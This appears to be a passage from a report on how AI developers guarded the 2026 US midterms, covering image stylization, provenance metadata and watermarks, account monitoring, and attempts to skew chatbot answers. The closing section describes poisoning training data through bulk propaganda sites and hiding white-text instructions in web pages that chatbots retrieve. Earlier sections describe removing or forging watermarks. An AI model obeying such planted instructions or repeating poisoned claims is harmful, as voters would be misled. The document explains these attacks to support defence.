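Substitution is the worst of the three responses for safety, since the hostile user gets a nearly finished fake. It is also bad for honest users. A local reporter who asks for an illustration of ballot tampering and gets a man holding letters may not notice the change, or may conclude that the tool doesn't work. Ahmed suggests that an outright refusal is sometimes better, and that is clearly right for realistic scenes of election fraud.

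When a tool refuses a request, it blocks satirists, teachers and newspaper art desks as well as hostile users, who can still try another tool.

As a compromise, OpenAI now "cartoonifies" images that depict election interference or that may discourage voting. OpenAI says this lowers the risk of people mistaking an imagined scene for documentary evidence, while still allowing illustration and social commentary. Its bans on election interference and voter demobilization still apply to cartoons.

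This suits satire well, because cartoonists have mocked elections for centuries without needing anyone to believe the scene was real. It also resembles much of what people made with AI in the 2024 campaign. Fortune (2024) described a video of Trump riding a cat while holding an assault rifle, and pictures of Harris in communist dress. Such images can be unfair or unpleasant, but few voters will mistake them for evidence.

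Journalists lose little when generators refuse to make realistic election fakes. A newspaper that illustrates a story about fraud claims with a realistic fake of the fraud risks misleading its readers, so a drawing is usually better. Teachers who want pupils to practise telling real photographs from generated ones lose more, but they could use fakes that fact-checkers have already exposed. Film-makers and election offices that train staff need realistic material, and they could apply for looser settings.

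Stylization works less well when the text itself is false. A voter may believe a cartoon poster that gives the wrong election date or falsely says a polling station has closed, because real election offices use cheerful drawings too. Developers should make their tools refuse these requests or replace the false details with a link to the election authority. Audio has no obvious equivalent of a cartoon. A tool could make a cloned voice sound comically robotic or add a spoken warning, but somebody could cut the warning out, so refusing is safer when the request is to impersonate an election official.

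Neither OpenAI nor Ahmed reports how often the rule turns harmless pictures into cartoons. A photograph of a long queue outside a polling station might discourage people from voting, but campaigners for more polling stations would have good reason to want one. The developer could count such unwanted cartoons before launch, as it does over-refusals.

OpenAI announced its rule on October 20, two weeks before election day, when many Americans had already voted. The rule could have started earlier, because image generators could draw cartoons long before 2026 and the false stories it addresses recur at every election. A company could have such a rule in place on the day it launches a generator.

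## Can marking generated content expose election fakes?

Image generators still produce convincing election fakes, so developers also mark their tools' output, hoping it can be identified later. Few people can still recognize generated images by eye. Das, in *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, reports that US adults recognized images from early versions of Midjourney about 71% of the time, but those from models released since 2025 only 54% of the time, barely better than guessing.

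Marks can expose fakes that careless people make with well-known tools. They are much less effective against a careful operation, which can use a tool that adds no marks or try to remove them. Marks also help only if somebody checks for them, and in 2026 chatbots and social networks often didn't.

### Signed metadata

C2PA is an open standard for recording where a file came from. It is named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that had more than 6,000 members and affiliates by early 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID*.

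When someone asks ChatGPT for a picture of a polling station, OpenAI's software writes a record, called a manifest, stating that OpenAI's tools generated the picture. It then computes a short string of characters, called a hash, from the picture's data and adds it to the manifest. Changing even one pixel produces a completely different hash, so the hash ties the manifest to that exact picture. OpenAI signs the manifest with a secret key. Only the holder of the key can produce the signature, but anyone can check it using a certificate that identifies OpenAI. The software stores the manifest in the picture's file as metadata, which isn't visible in the picture itself.

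A newspaper that receives the file can use software to check the signature and confirm that nobody has altered the manifest. The software also looks for the signer on a list of trusted organizations. Finally, it recomputes the hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. The two won't match if someone has added a candidate to the picture since OpenAI signed it.

*From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that a signature gives cryptographic assurance, whereas a watermark detector gives a statistical answer. But a valid signature shows only who made a statement and that nobody has changed it, so readers must still rely on the signer for the statement's truth.

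The main weakness is that anyone can delete the manifest without changing how the picture looks. People also lose it by accident. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, resizing, format changes and screenshots among the causes.

### Hidden watermarks

Google DeepMind's SynthID puts the signal in the content itself. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for pictures, which Google has used to mark more than ten billion images and video frames.

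The system's encoder adds a pattern of tiny changes to the pixels of a finished picture, and its decoder scores how strongly any picture shows that pattern. Google trains the two together, altering the marked pictures in everyday ways, such as compressing them, before passing them to the decoder. The training rewards a pattern that people can't see and that the decoder can still find after these alterations.

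The decoder reports a watermark when the score passes a threshold. Google has to choose that threshold by balancing two rates:

- The true positive rate is the share of marked pictures that the decoder detects.
- The false positive rate is the share of unmarked pictures that it wrongly flags.

As with classifiers, a lower threshold catches more but also raises more false alarms. When Gowal and colleagues compared SynthID with other methods, they set each one to a false positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, a social network that scanned a million genuine photographs would wrongly flag about 1,000 of them.

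A stronger pattern survives more editing but is easier to see. The problem is worst in pictures with little detail, such as logos and sparse drawings, where even small changes show. A false notice that a polling station has moved may be hard to mark because it could be little more than black lettering on a white page.

Watermarking inconveniences honest users very little. Google aims to add only a single-digit percentage to image generation time, and no requests are refused. A developer can also measure both error rates before launch, so hidden watermarks meet the test of feasibility at release more easily than most safeguards.

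Text is much harder to mark because it has no pixels to adjust. A developer can instead make the model favour certain words, so that a detector finds them more often than chance would explain. This pattern is hard to detect without a lot of text. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of the research, notes that SynthID's text version requires long passages and that paraphrasing easily defeats another well-known method. A watermark is therefore unlikely to work on a two-line post giving the wrong polling hours.

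### Visible labels

A voter scrolling on a phone can see a visible label without first suspecting that the image is fake or uploading it to a detector. Meta puts such a label on the photorealistic images it generates, and Snapchat adds a small ghost icon, according to *AI Watermarking* (2026).

Labels also seem to help chatbots. When NewsGuard showed them AI-generated videos, the chatbots appeared to search more thoroughly for fact checks of the videos' claims if there was a visible watermark.

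But a hostile user can crop a label out or ask another tool to paint over it, as the Brennan Center's testers did with the marking on ChatGPT's fake memo. Honest users may also dislike a company's logo on a poster or classroom slide. This gives developers a commercial reason to drop visible labels, though that may not be why Google dropped Gemini's.

### What survives sharing

Most election pictures pass through several phones and apps before anyone checks them. The three kinds of mark survive this differently.

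| What happens to the picture | C2PA metadata | Hidden watermark | Visible label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone takes a screenshot | Lost | Usually survives | Survives |
| An app compresses or resizes it | Often lost | Usually survives | Survives |
| Someone uploads it to a social network | Often lost | Usually survives | Survives |
| Someone crops it heavily | Often lost | Sometimes lost | Lost if it was in the part removed |
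| Someone photographs it on a screen | Lost | Sometimes lost | Survives |
| Someone tries to remove the mark | Very easy | Harder, but possible | Easy |

*From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports that SynthID's robustness for images is above 99% under common edits, and that Stable Signature, a rival method, stays above 90% after 90% of the picture is cropped away. Such figures depend heavily on which edits the testers choose. Gowal and colleagues criticize earlier studies for leaving out simple changes, such as small rotations and flips. They also criticize studies that set a different threshold for each kind of edit, because a working detector has to use one threshold for all of them.

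Tests outside the laboratory have found weaknesses in detection tools. The European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) reports that SynthID's detector missed a generated image when someone photographed it on a screen. In July, Reuters found that Meta's new detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping. Meta replied that the tool was a preview and that heavy cropping could remove the signal.

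Deliberate removal is a bigger problem. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) cites a proof that generative AI can remove a broad class of invisible image watermarks. People have posted tools online that they claim will remove SynthID. Gowal and colleagues accept that perfect security is impossible and try to make attacks difficult and expensive.

A public detector makes watermarks easier to remove, because someone can keep editing a picture and uploading it until the detector finds nothing. Developers can slow this down by limiting how many checks each person makes, but journalists need to make many checks on election night. Developers could give newsrooms and election offices higher limits than the public.

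*Editing Away the Evidence* (2026) suggests using both metadata and watermarks, since metadata can hold a detailed history and a watermark is more likely to survive. The two can occasionally contradict each other, for example if a file carries a generator's watermark and a signed record that doesn't mention AI. A checking tool should then show both findings rather than choose between them.

### What OpenAI and Google offer

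OpenAI started adding C2PA metadata to DALL·E 3 images in early 2024. In May 2026 it also began putting Google's SynthID watermark in images from ChatGPT, its coding agent Codex and its API. It extended SynthID to audio in July and started expanding its provenance work to text in the European Union in October.

It also launched a public website where anyone can check a file for either mark. By December, OpenAI listed images, audio files and PDFs as supported, but not video. A false clip is therefore harder to check than a false photograph, although the EBU reports that some journalists try uploading screenshots of it.

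OpenAI says that if the tool finds a mark, the image came from OpenAI's tools, with rare errors. A mark doesn't confirm that the image is accurate or unedited, or that whoever posted it described it honestly. If the tool finds nothing, OpenAI draws no conclusion, because the image may have lost its marks, come from an unsupported source or been made before the marks were introduced.

Google applies SynthID across its generative products, and anyone can upload a picture, video or recording to Gemini and ask whether Google's AI made it. Gemini can also read C2PA metadata. In five tests, NewsGuard removed the visible watermarks from images made with Google's generator, and Gemini recognized all five. Gemini did poorly on videos from OpenAI's Sora.

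This kind of check can quickly settle an argument about whether an image is AI-generated. When a compromising picture of Donald Trump and Bill Clinton went viral, Gizmodo used Gemini to confirm that Google's image generator had made it.

A voter who doesn't know which tool made a picture may have to try several detectors. OpenAI and Google both use SynthID, but each company's detector looks for that company's own marks. Meta has its own watermark, Content Seal, and TikTok has a separate detector for its parent company's tools.

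In August 2026, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, and the human rights group WITNESS examined 13 large providers and found that seven had no dedicated public detector. New laws in California and the European Union had just begun to require detection tools. Of the detectors that were available, only one recognized every test image from its own company's generator.

### What a missing mark means

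A mark can show that a picture came from a participating tool, but a missing mark gives almost no evidence about where the picture came from.

Suppose 1,000 fake pictures circulate before an election. Tools that add marks made 600 of them, and 80% of those marks survive until someone checks. A checker with access to every company's detector could then identify 480 of the fakes. Another 120 had a mark and lost it, and 400 never had one.

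Better watermarks would help identify only the fakes that were marked in the first place. If 95% of those marks survived, the checker could identify 570 fakes. If all of them survived, it could identify 600.

If the checker also receives 1,000 genuine photographs, none of which has a mark, then 1,520 pictures have no detectable mark, and 520 of them (34%) are fake. Finding no mark therefore lowers the chance that a picture is fake from 50% to 34%, which is far from showing that it is real.

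Even this is too optimistic if a foreign state runs its own open-weight model without a watermark. None of its fakes has a mark, so finding no mark leaves the chance that an item is fake at 50%. The Next Web similarly noted that OpenAI's marks can't help with images from less scrupulous sources.

The 60% figure is also likely to fall as hostile users learn which tools add marks and avoid them. Lone pranksters may never bother to avoid these tools, so marks are more useful against them than the overall success rate suggests.

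### Why chatbots miss the marks

A voter who sees a suspicious picture may ask a chatbot whether it is real. In its 2026 study, the Brennan Center gave chatbots fake election pictures, audio and video that AI tools had just made and asked whether they were authentic. Ahmed reports that most answered wrongly, even about images they had generated themselves.

Norden told Hendrix that in some answers, chatbots linked generated images to real events and credited them to real photographers. A voter who rightly suspected a fake could be given a false source for it.

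California's AI Transparency Act took effect on August 2, requiring large providers to put provenance data in the images they generate. After that date, Gemini was the only chatbot in the team's tests that used this data. It became better at recognizing generated images, but its answers were less confident, describing what it had found in the metadata and telling the user to look for other evidence. Ahmed found that in October most chatbots still weren't checking for such labels.

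This should be one of the easier failures to fix. A chatbot that judges a picture only by its appearance has much the same problem as a person, but its developer can run a detector on the uploaded file before the model answers. OpenAI already lets other developers use its checks through a programming interface. If the detector finds nothing, the chatbot should say that it can't tell whether the picture is real, because it could be an unmarked fake.

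### Platforms that don't show the marks

Most voters won't check a picture, so social networks have to read the marks and display a label. Indicator has twice tested whether they do, by posting generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube.

Indicator published 516 posts in its first audit, in 2025, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them (33%). The second audit, in 2026, used more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best, labelling 67%, while YouTube labelled about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images (14%) and was the only platform that hadn't improved.

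These were fairly easy cases, because the material came from large companies that had promised to make it identifiable. Indicator found that the results depended on the tool, the platform and even the device used for the upload. Meta, for example, didn't seem to be adding C2PA metadata to pictures from its own AI site, despite sitting on C2PA's steering committee.

Some platforms read the metadata but don't show it to users. Andy Parsons, who works on content authenticity at Adobe, told Indicator that platforms sometimes use it only internally. Other platforms strip the metadata when users upload a file. Starting in January 2027, California will ban large platforms from doing this knowingly, according to ComplexDiscovery.

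In the invented example, a checker could identify 480 of the 1,000 fakes. If platforms labeled half of those, voters would see a warning on 240, or 24% of the total. Fakes that spread through private messages might get no label.

OpenAI suggests that social networks could also use marks when deciding which civic content to recommend. They should be cautious, because a mark shows which tool made a picture, not whether the picture is deceptive. Demoting all marked content would hide a cartoonist's work and a small campaign's honest flyer, but let through an unmarked fake picture of ballots thrown in a bin.

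### When people dismiss real footage as fake

As fakes improve, a politician caught on camera can more plausibly claim that the recording is AI-generated. This advantage is often called the liar's dividend. The politician doesn't have to use AI or prove the claim, only give supporters a reason to doubt what they saw.

Chatbots are also unreliable for settling these disputes. The Tow Center gave seven chatbots ten photographs by professional photojournalists and asked them to confirm that each was real and identify where and when it was taken. Columbia Journalism Review reported that their answers were often wrong.

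Marks can make the problem worse if people misread them. Gizmodo told readers that if Gemini finds SynthID in a photo, "you know it's not real." That was right about the picture of Trump and Clinton, but it is too strong as a general rule, because Google's tools also mark pictures that they have only edited. If a reporter uses one of these tools to brighten a genuine photograph of a long queue outside a polling station, someone who wants to deny that the queue existed can point to the watermark. Detectors should label marked pictures as "generated or edited" by an AI tool, unless they can distinguish between the two.

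A hostile actor could also add a mark to genuine content. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* cites practical attacks that transplant watermarks from one image to another in open-source systems. Someone who could do this with a mark the public trusts could take a genuine video of an official breaking the rules and make it test as AI-generated. Developers therefore need to test whether outsiders can forge their marks as well as remove them.

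Signing genuine material is a better defence than marking generated content. Camera makers and news organizations are adopting C2PA, so a photographer can attach a signed record of a picture's origin when taking it, and an editor can check that record before publication. Election offices could sign their notices and their footage of the count in the same way. They should keep the signed originals on their own websites, where voters can still find them after a social network strips the metadata from a copy.

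OpenAI's Makanju (2024) told Senator Mark Warner that users might come to expect provenance metadata. That expectation would help newspapers and election offices, but it could hurt a voter who films a real problem at a polling station on an old phone. The video would have no credentials, and anyone embarrassed by it could cite the missing credentials as evidence that it was fake.

A valid record also does not prove that the events in a video were what they seemed. The Russian video of ballots being destroyed in Pennsylvania was staged with physical props, so a camera that supported C2PA would have correctly signed it as real footage.

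## How are hostile users found and stopped after release?

A developer that hosts its model can monitor use after release, compare accounts, and close those that belong to an influence operation. Companies have exposed dozens of covert campaigns this way, some before they had an audience. Monitoring works best against people who use a service heavily for weeks, and is poor at catching someone who needs only a single fake. The number of operations a company catches is also a poor guide to how many go undetected.

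### One account, from signal to ban

Suppose a marketing agency signs up for a hosted chatbot six weeks before a national election. Over three days, the agency asks for batches of 50 short posts praising the energy minister, each in the voice of a different citizen. The model refuses a few requests but writes most of the posts because they look like ordinary advertising copy.

The company logs each request and answer, along with the time and the account's details. A classifier flags several of the batches as possible astroturfing. The account stays open, but the flags prompt the company to search for related accounts, such as ones that pay with the same card or send nearly identical instructions, and it finds four.

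An investigator then has to work out what the five accounts are for. Campaigns, charities and shops all ask for batches of posts, so she looks for the finished posts online. She finds dozens on X, under profiles that were all created in the same week and claim to belong to nurses, students and farmers. The agency is inventing supporters, which the company's usage policy forbids.

Few software companies have staff experienced in this work, so they often recruit from outside. OpenAI's Ben Nimmo, for example, previously led global threat intelligence at Meta and co-founded a research lab that studies online deception, according to OpenAI's *Event Replay* (2025).

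A tip from a journalist or another AI company could have started the same investigation.

The company can warn the agency, restrict its access or close the accounts. It closes all five accounts at once and tells the agency how to appeal. It also sends the list of fake profiles to X, because closing the chatbot accounts doesn't remove posts already online. The company turns the investigator's notes into a new detection rule in case the agency returns, and later publishes a report so that others can look for the same operation.

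Several parts of this system have to work on launch day. Logging comes first, since nobody can investigate requests the company never recorded. The company also needs a basic classifier, a way to search for linked accounts, an address for tips and an appeals process. Somebody must have the authority to suspend an account at any hour. Public reports and more specific detection rules can come later, since the rules depend on seeing real operations.

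### Why a flag is not enough

Abuse is so rare that even a very accurate classifier flags mostly innocent people. Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 10 million conversations are abusive, in a hypothetical case. A classifier that catches 99% of the abusive conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would flag 99 abusive conversations and about 10,000 innocent ones.

- It correctly flags 99 of the 100 abusive conversations.
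- It wrongly flags 0.1% of the other 9,999,900, or about 10,000.
- In total it flags about 10,100 conversations, of which about 1% are abusive.

This is called the base-rate problem. If the company closed an account after every flag, it would punish roughly 100 innocent users for each abusive conversation it caught. If employees instead spent five minutes reading each flagged conversation, the work would take about 840 hours, or 21 weeks for one full-time employee.

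The real rate of abuse seems to be similar. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 0.002% of conversations broke the company's election rules, based on a sample of 250,000 from a single week. That is twice the rate in the example, so about 2% of the same classifier's flags would be correct. The estimate is rough, because 0.002% of 250,000 is only five conversations. It also leaves out any abuse that Anthropic's analysis missed.

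A better classifier helps, but even one that wrongly flagged only 0.01% of honest conversations would still produce about 1,000 false alarms, and only 9% of its flags would be correct.

Investigators can identify hostile users much more reliably by counting flags per account. Suppose the 100 abusive conversations come from five accounts with 20 each, while two million honest users have about five conversations each. If false flags were random, an honest user's chance of getting three or more would be about 10 × 0.001³, or one in 100 million. Sending every account with at least three flags to an investigator would identify all five hostile accounts and almost certainly no honest ones.

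False flags aren't random, though. A novelist writing about a rigged election will set off the classifier repeatedly, and so will a researcher who studies propaganda. If 200 honest users are like this, investigators have 205 accounts to examine, which takes about 100 hours at half an hour each. A person who reads the whole account can usually tell a novelist from a propagandist.

This method doesn't work on someone who makes only one or two requests. The magician who cloned President Biden's voice for the New Hampshire robocall produced two versions of one recording. An account used like that never shows a pattern, so the developer has to stop the request itself, with a refusal or a consent check.

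### How companies found real operations

Several large companies publish threat reports describing hostile activity they have found and how they responded. In the June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI welcomed recent reports from Google and Anthropic. Microsoft also publishes its own.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains how the company found each of nine influence operations. It also rates their reach on the six-point scale that OpenAI used for its Russian and Iranian cases in October.

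| Operation | How Anthropic found it | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Russian-run radio and online content in the Central African Republic | Tip from outside researchers | 4 |
| About 70 fake news sites traced to a French advertising agency | Its own investigations | 2 |
| Election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia | Its own detection systems | 2 |
| Articles and scripts for Russian state media | Its own detection systems | Not rated |
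| Campaign planning for Iranian state institutions | Its own investigations | 3 |
| Fake news for rural Bangladesh | Its own investigations | 3 |
| Impersonation of an activist, linked to an exiled Iranian opposition group | Its own investigations | 2 |
| Fake grassroots posts in Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | 1 |
| Campaign against the Muslim Brotherhood, linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates | Its own investigations | 3 |

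Many of these operations had repetitive patterns that a single conversation would not reveal. The Bangladeshi operator used 29 accounts, but the requests came in fixed batches of 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts. In Kenya, the operator asked for exactly 50 tweets at a time and used the same template to advertise shops, so one batch could easily have passed for marketing. The French agency's websites published almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other.

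OpenAI has also linked accounts through their activity on other platforms. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that wrote prompts in Chinese asking for social media comments in English. Investigators found some of those comments on X. They also noticed that profiles from two apparently separate campaigns had quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours. An image matched one from an older operation, but the investigators said this wasn't enough to establish a connection.

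Some operators practically identified themselves. One of the Chinese groups uploaded a report on its strategy for influencing public opinion. NPR reports that updates the Russians behind Dark Clark wrote for their bosses revealed details of campaigns nobody had previously attributed to Russia. Several of Anthropic's Iranian users repeatedly named their employers while talking to Claude.

An AI company rarely sees a whole operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that hostile actors may use different models at different stages. The October 2025 edition describes a probably Russian operation that returned after an earlier ban and asked ChatGPT for video prompts, apparently to use with other models. AI companies also tend to see only part of a hacking operation. Anthropic saw Russian spies use Claude to build and run their tools, while Microsoft had described in July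 2026 how the spies' hotel Wi-Fi technique stole data and delivered malware.

This makes tips more valuable than they might seem from two cases out of nine. OpenAI sent the tip about Kenya after noticing a banned operator returning to its own service. Without that tip, Anthropic might have taken much longer to connect those batches of tweets.

Anthropic says it can often act earlier than a social network because it sees people planning a campaign and writing the material. This advantage doesn't always let it act before an election. A former editor at a Russian state outlet, who used Claude to write articles, spread false claims about Moldova's president before the parliamentary election of September 28, 2025. Anthropic's report covers activity it disrupted from December 2025 onwards, so the company acted at least two months after the vote.

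### Why nobody knows how many they miss

OpenAI announced several bans of this kind in 2026. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a ban on a content farm linked to Russia's Rybar network. *OpenAI bans pro-Russia ChatGPT accounts used to spread pro-Kremlin content* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports a ban on a pro-Russian group that promoted an Israel-based think tank using misattributed research. A longer list of bans could mean that more people are abusing the service, that investigators have become better at finding them, or that the company has decided to publish more.

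The published cases are also a skewed sample. Anthropic chose its nine cases because they were notable or new. Operators who name their employers are easier to identify than those who don't, so threat reports probably make hostile actors look more careless than they are. Providers of hosted models can't see what people do with open-weight models on their own computers, and OpenAI reports that Chinese strategy for such operations emphasizes running open-weight models locally.

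Comparing separate investigations would give a better estimate of the total number of operations. Suppose one team finds 20 operations and another finds 15, with three on both lists. The second team found three of the first team's 20, or 15%. If its 15 are also 15% of all operations, the total is about 100. Together the teams found 32, so they missed about 68.

Biologists estimate animal populations in much the same way, but propagandists vary more than animals do. Careless operations are likely to appear on both lists and careful ones on neither, which makes the estimate too low. Sharing tips also lowers the estimate, because it increases the overlap between the lists.

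A developer can get firmer figures by testing itself. A red team could run harmless practice operations on the service without warning the investigators, then record how many they find and how quickly. The result would apply only to the kinds of operation the red team thought of. Still, a company that reported finding 14 of 20 practice operations within a week would tell the public much more than one that reported 20 bans.

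### Limiting who can do what

Developers can also make abuse slower or more expensive before anyone has to investigate it. An identity check, which asks for something such as a phone number, payment card or official document, makes it harder to replace a banned account and easier to link accounts with the same owner. It is far from a complete barrier. Anthropic blocks access from Iran, but the Iranian operators still got accounts.

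Strict checks also exclude people who have no suitable documents and dissidents who have good reason to hide their names, so developers should reserve these checks for risky features and unusually heavy use.

A rate limit caps how much one account can do in a given period. The French agency's network published at least 8,913 articles. Under a hypothetical limit of 50 articles a day, one account would have needed about 178 days to write them. A newsroom translating its own reporting might hit the same limit and need an exemption. The limit would not stop a prankster who wants only one false polling notice.

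In a staged release, the developer first offers a new model to a small group and widens access later. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, whose ability to find software flaws could help attackers as well as defenders. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organizations early access so they could secure critical software. In April 2026, the Brennan Center urged Anthropic to consider extending this protection to the software that elections depend on.

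Staged release gives defenders time to prepare, but nobody knows how much. *Securing the Vote Against Autonomous AI* argues that election officials should assume hostile states already have models like Mythos Preview. If they do, delaying a release protects voters more from amateurs than from foreign intelligence services.

OpenAI uses a related approach called trusted access, which gives verified users models for cyber defence that it doesn't offer to everyone. By October 2026, OpenAI had offered this access free to state election authorities and to voting-system manufacturers registered with the US Election Assistance Commission. A manufacturer could use the models to look for ways into its own machines before an attacker does. OpenAI has also offered manufacturers Codex Security, a tool that finds flaws in code, checks that they are real and helps fix them.

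CyberScoop's *OpenAI heralds cybersecurity, election interference safeguard plans for 2026 midterms* points out that parts of the original plan repackaged earlier announcements. The plan's offer to election authorities is still one of its more useful parts, because it strengthens defenders without restricting anyone's speech. But the offer names state authorities, while counties and towns run most American elections. Even when a manufacturer finds a flaw in its voting-machine software, officials often can't install a fix until the changed software passes new tests, so a flaw found in October may still be there in November.

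Verifying users can also make a safeguard less of a burden on honest ones. *U.S. elections readiness* describes an Anthropic programme that gives life scientists models with looser restrictions on biology. Film studios and election offices could get looser image settings in the same way.

### The election-night teams of 2026

In late October 2026, OpenAI launched an Election Operations Center, which journalists called a war room. WPXI's *Election 2026* (2026) reports that it was due to stay open until officials had counted every vote. Josh Lawson, OpenAI's head of civic and strategic risk, said it brought the company's teams together to respond quickly and enforce its policies. *OpenAI starts election ‘war room’ to monitor products during midterm races* (Parks, 2026) reports that the center was also meant to stop OpenAI's own models from acting in "a rogue way".

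Anthropic also set up a war room, which neither it nor OpenAI had done before, according to 陈 (2026) in *OpenAI与Anthropic首次设立“选举作战室”，严防中期选举虚假信息*. Newton (2026), in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms*, calls the idea "an old playbook".

The main benefit of having a team is speed, since a false report that polling stations have closed needs a response even if the investigator is away for the weekend. A good team would include someone who can suspend accounts and someone who can change a classifier, and it would have direct contacts at election offices and social networks.

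Election Day also makes the base-rate problem worse. The share of US conversations on Claude.ai that were specifically about elections or voting rose from 0.51% in Anthropic's October sample to more than 5% on Election Day, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). If a classifier wrongly flags a fixed share of honest election conversations, its false alarms increase about tenfold just when investigators have the least time. Developers should rehearse with that many alarms and decide beforehand which ones can wait.

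Anthropic reports that misuse "remained rare" during the midterms. This is reassuring, though it doesn't show that the war rooms prevented anything.

The companies could not have stopped most of the trouble that outside monitors saw, because people can misrepresent a real equipment failure without an image generator. Open Measures' *After the Vote* describes thousands of accounts spreading reports of power cuts and machine errors at polling places and suggesting sabotage. That night, many of the same accounts claimed that the vote totals were statistically implausible. The rumours faded after President Trump said he was willing to accept the results.

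### Who gets to read political conversations?

To monitor a chatbot, a company has to let software scan everyone's political conversations and let some employees read a few of them. *Mapping America’s Political Conversations with Claude* cites a New York Times report that Americans were photographing their ballots and asking chatbots to help fill them out. A company that logs such a conversation may have a record of how someone planned to vote, which the secret ballot is supposed to keep private.

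Employees could misuse these records, thieves could steal them, and a government could demand them. Some people may also stop asking about politics if they think a stranger might read the answer. That would be a loss, because most people who asked Claude about the midterms wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood on an issue.

Companies also have their own political interests. OpenAI, which needs a lot of data centres, banned a Chinese group that was complaining that data centres raise Americans' electricity bills. It had a good reason, because the operators were posing as Americans, and it acknowledged that the public concerns were real. But it was judging an attack on its own industry, using evidence that outsiders can only partly check.

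Critics on the right already accuse AI companies of bias against conservatives. Tech Policy Press notes that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg made politically neutral donations to support election infrastructure in 2020, and that Trump later threatened him with jail. A team that closes political accounts can expect similar suspicion from the side whose accounts it closes.

The developers' election statements give only brief assurances about monitoring. OpenAI says it monitors "with privacy safeguards in place and clear review processes". Anthropic says its classifiers and investigators let it concentrate on real misuse without hindering millions of ordinary conversations. Neither company explains in its statement how long it would keep a photograph of a ballot, which employees could open it, or when it would give it to the police.

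Monitoring is still justified on hosted services, because without it covert operations could continue until a journalist happened to notice them. But it also intrudes on the privacy of innocent users. In the base-rate example, employees who read every flagged conversation would read about 10,000 innocent ones to find 99 abusive ones. If they examined only accounts with repeated flags, they would look into about 200 innocent people, though they would learn more about each.

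Developers can reduce the intrusion further. They can hide names and ballot photographs until an investigator shows a need to see them, and require a colleague's approval before anyone views a user's account. They should also delete ordinary logs after a fixed period. Deletion makes it harder to recognize an operator who returns after a year, but developers can still keep the records of accounts they have banned.

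Outsiders need figures to judge whether a company follows such rules. The company should publish how many accounts its employees reviewed, how many of those they banned, and how many bans it reversed on appeal. If employees reviewed 5,000 accounts and banned 20, they were reading far too many innocent people's conversations.

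## How can hostile actors distort what a chatbot tells voters?

Hostile actors can publish false material on the web that a chatbot may then repeat to voters. This is an attack on the chatbot rather than misuse of it, and closing accounts doesn't stop it because the attacker doesn't need one. Studies from 2025 and 2026 show that such attacks can work, mainly on subjects that few reliable sources cover. But most of the wrong answers testers got about voting in the 2026 midterms look like ordinary mistakes.

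### How false material gets into an answer

Suppose someone wants voters in one county to believe that officials won't count ballots left in drop boxes.

Hostile actors could try to get a false claim into a model's training data by posting it on thousands of pages before the developer next collects text from the web. A model trained on enough copies of a claim may repeat it without looking anything up. This method is slow, and the attackers can't tell whether the developer filtered the pages out. If it works, though, the false claim can stay in the model until the developer retrains or replaces it.

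Attackers can distort a chatbot's answers more quickly through search. Many chatbots look for recent information on the web and summarize what they find, a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), so an attacker needs only a page that the search returns. Getting a page returned is difficult for a common question such as how to register in Ohio, because official sites and newspapers have already answered it. It is much easier in a data void, a subject on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. An attacker can create a void by inventing an event, since nobody else will have written about it.

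The attacker can also hide instructions in a web page, for example as white text on a white background, to make any chatbot that reads the page warn users against drop boxes. The chatbot receives the page's text along with the user's question and may follow the hidden instruction as if the user had typed it. Developers can remove invisible text and train models to treat web pages as information rather than commands, but neither defence is complete. The main election tests of 2026 covered false claims but not hidden instructions, so there is little evidence on how well this attack would work against voters.

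### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to plant falsehoods in chatbots is Pravda, a Moscow-based network of websites. It publishes Kremlin claims in bulk so that search engines and programs that collect web text will pick them up. The commander of Ukraine's drone forces warns that Russia has flooded chatbots with millions of fake articles (Mukhina, 2026, *How one invented claim becomes a chatbot’s confident answer in cognitive warfare*). He speaks for one side in the war, and his figure may cover more than Pravda.

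In early 2025, NewsGuard audited ten leading AI tools, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. The tools repeated false claims from the Russian disinformation network Pravda 33% of the time, according to a Czech blog post about the audit, *Ruská dezinformační síť „Pravda“ otravuje západní modely umělé inteligence* (Pepik Hipik and Knižní kočka, 2026).

A later study by the British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian propaganda outlet that Yevgeny Prigozhin founded and the European Union has sanctioned. InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one answer in six supported or strengthened the outlet's claims. Another 31% used the claims without naming their source, and 52% rebutted them. Mistral responded that it takes disinformation extremely seriously, and OpenAI said that ChatGPT cites its sources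 openly and filters harmful content.

The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports the highest rates. The Index tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects that mainstream news had barely covered. Both repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers.

Greene and Shapiro (2026), in *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, built an automated system to audit chatbots on a large scale and found that leading chatbots repeat and cite Kremlin propaganda much less often than earlier work suggested. This was true of questions about stories the Kremlin was promoting, and even more so of general questions about Ukraine. More than half of the answers that did give the Kremlin's view also cast doubt on it.

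### Why the studies disagree

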